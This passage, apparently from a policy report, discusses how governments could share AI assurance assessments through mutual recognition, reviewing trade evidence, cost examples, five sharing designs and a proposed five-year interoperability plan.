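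In the illustrative example, India's $2 million would pay for four or five core assessments, or roughly 30 sets of national checks. A country with that budget would learn far more by accepting other countries' core assessments and spending its money on tests in local languages and tests for local forms of discrimination. Dias similarly recommends a universal baseline of methods that countries adapt to their own needs. Part of that baseline already exists as free software, including Britain's Inspect, Singapore's Moonshot and Anthropic's Petri.

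Rules that keep data within a country make AI testing harder. Kenya's data protection law and other countries' localisation rules forced AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, to test AI with techniques that leave the data on local devices. Dias argues that anonymising the data could have protected privacy just as well at a fraction of the cost.

Foreign demand drives much of the assurance work in these countries. One interviewee told Dias that mainly companies with international clients bought assurance, because of laws such as the EU's AI Act. A software firm in Nairobi that needs evidence for European customers has little reason to hire a Kenyan assessor if Europe won't accept the result. Recognition could therefore help a local assurance industry grow, while a Kenyan rule requiring Kenyan certifiers would make that firm pay for a second assessment without giving it the evidence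 its customers want.

However, Dias warns that overly demanding professional standards can drive assessors in poorer countries out of business, because these assessors often lack internationally recognised credentials. A common core written by rich countries could exclude them as effectively as a nationality rule.

### What recognition has done for trade

AI assurance is too new for good evidence on the effects of recognition, but economists have studied agreements covering ordinary goods. The OECD's *Trade and economic effects of IRC* (2019), a study of international regulatory cooperation, applied a gravity model to trade data from 1995 to 2013. Gravity models predict how much two countries trade from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Countries that already trade heavily are more likely to sign agreements, which can make the agreements look more effective than they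 are. To reduce this problem, the study compared each pair of countries with itself over time.

When a trade agreement provided for countries to recognise each other's testing and certification, trade was about 13% higher in the main estimate, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 27%. The estimate fell to 5% in a version of the analysis that allowed the effects to build up over several years. Recognition seems to increase trade, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

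Agreements in which countries recognise each other's product rules or adopt the same ones had no significant effect in the main estimate. The economists think this may be because such agreements are much harder to carry out. If so, governments can keep their own rules for AI and still gain a good deal by accepting each other's test results, as they would under a common core.

The OECD also found that legally enforceable terms had the strongest effect on trade, although the evidence was better for food safety rules than for technical standards. This is a bad sign for the joint statements on AI that governments signed in 2026, which are not binding. However, the study covered goods, and it measured trade, not whether the products were safer.

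Recognition agreements can hurt countries outside them. Chen and Mattoo (2004) found in *Regionalism in Standards* that when a region adopted common standards, excluded developing countries exported less to it, possibly because their firms found stricter standards harder to meet. Mutual recognition agreements did better for these countries, unless they contained restrictive rules about where products were made. An AI agreement would repeat that mistake if it accepted test reports only for models made in member countries.

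Some evidence also supports relying on accreditors. Blind's *Mutual Recognition of Accreditation* finds that, from 2000 to 2008, countries that recognised each other's quality management certificates traded more food, drink and tobacco with one another than other countries did. The benefit was greatest for access to rich markets. Some countries may have joined the agreement because they already traded a lot, so it may not explain all of the difference.

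Duplicate testing can also continue under an agreement that promotes mutual recognition. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada encourages such recognition, and its committee on technical barriers met four times between 2020 and 2024. IMCO (2026), a Mexican research centre, reports that companies still have to test and certify their products separately in each country. It suggests agreements for particular sectors, like the one the United States and Mexico have for telecoms equipment. The two countries signed it in May 2011, and the United States put it into effect in September 2017, according to NIST's *US-Mexico MRA*.

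### Five ways to share an assessment

| Design | What stays national | What others reuse | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of accreditors | Product rules and buying decisions | Certificates and test reports from any accredited certifier | Nothing obliges buyers to accept them |
| Common core with national annexes | Checks on local law, language and conditions | The core assessment | Countries repeat core work in their annexes |
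| Joint assessments | Each government's verdict and its secret tests | One team's access and findings | The developer withdraws access |
| Cleared local subsidiaries of foreign certifiers | Staff, premises and records | The parent company's methods and earlier results | The country has too few experts who can get clearance |
| Tiers by sensitivity | Assessment of the most sensitive systems | Assessments of everything else | Officials put most systems in the top tier |

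Recognising accreditors is the cheapest design to set up, because accreditors already check one another. Governments would have to write acceptance into their laws and contracts and keep it there even when trade becomes unbalanced, which the FCC did not do. The design also depends on the quality of the underlying standards, and AI standards don't yet settle how to measure bias or robustness.

A common core deals with this better because everyone has to agree on what it contains. The five medical regulators that share an audit programme already work this way. But cautious officials may gradually expand their annexes. If each of the eight countries repeated 60% of the core, the total in the example would rise from €880,000 to €2.8 million. Requiring each government to explain what every annex check adds to the core would make it harder to expand annexes quietly.

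Joint assessments suit systems that few people can test. Working together takes time, but even if it doubled the price of the core, the total would be €1.28 million. Private firms can do this too. In 2025 Singapore matched 17 organisations that used AI with 16 testing firms from nine places, according to Dias. One tester, based in Canada and Sweden, was matched with a Taiwanese company that makes recruitment software.

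Joint assessment of the most advanced models is weakest where it depends on developers to grant access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit Britain's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and with attracting excellent staff on lower pay than companies offer. But they say its voluntary access to models has been under threat. If a developer refused access, every government relying on a joint assessment would lose its evidence at once. Developers could also refuse national teams without legal powers, so the remedy is a legal right of access, like the EU's.

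Cleared local subsidiaries address secrecy and legal responsibility, but they don't save money by themselves. If the subsidiary has to redo the core assessment in every country, the vendor still pays €3.68 million, and the same parent company collects most of it. Costs fall when local staff can rely on work that colleagues have done elsewhere and repeat only a sample of it. Small countries may not have enough business to attract a subsidiary, and small testing firms can't afford to open eight of them.

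Tiers limit the added cost when some governments won't share. If two of the eight countries wanted their own core assessment for security reasons and the other six shared one, the total would be €1.68 million, less than half the cost of full duplication. Tiers work only if someone other than the cautious official chooses a system's tier, or at least reviews the choice.

### A five-year plan

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, set out a plan for governments that combines several of these designs. They wrote it for CEIMIA, an AI research centre in Montreal, with funding from Google's charitable arm. The phases overlap:

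1. Months 1 to 18. Governments agree on definitions, risk categories and ways of measuring AI, and set up offices to coordinate with other countries.
2. Months 12 to 36. They test shared rules in small pilot schemes, in sectors such as health, finance and defence.
3. Months 24 to 48. They build systems for independent auditing and sign agreements to recognise each other's AI audits and certificates.
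4. Months 36 to 60. They expand the successful pilots, create permanent bodies to keep the rules up to date, and require vendors to meet international standards in public contracts.

Putting measurement first is right, and Faveri and colleagues give a good example of what happens otherwise. In 2011 the European Commission published a definition of nanomaterials before standard methods for measuring them existed, and a costly research project then had to supply the methods. The plan also leaves room for national differences. Faveri and colleagues want a narrow "common backbone" of shared standards, modelled on the internet's basic protocol, which connects very different networks because it specifies so little. They would extend the international recognition of accreditors to AI, and they prefer agreements based on verification, so that recognition can survive a loss of trust between governments.

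The timetable looks optimistic. A government that started when the plan came out in November 2025 would sign its recognition agreements between late 2027 and late 2029. The US-Mexico telecoms agreement took more than six years to go from signature to use, and it covered equipment that laboratories already knew how to test. The EU's rules for the most sensitive uses of AI take effect in December 2027, so vendors may be paying for separate assessments before the first agreement is signed.

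The plan introduces public purchasing too late. Governments can accept foreign test reports in their own contracts without a treaty. A ministry could start now with a chatbot or a translation tool, where a mistake would be embarrassing rather than dangerous. It could ask to see the full report, repeat a few of the tests and publish its findings. Officials would learn which foreign assessors do careful work, and they would have evidence to use when negotiations begin.
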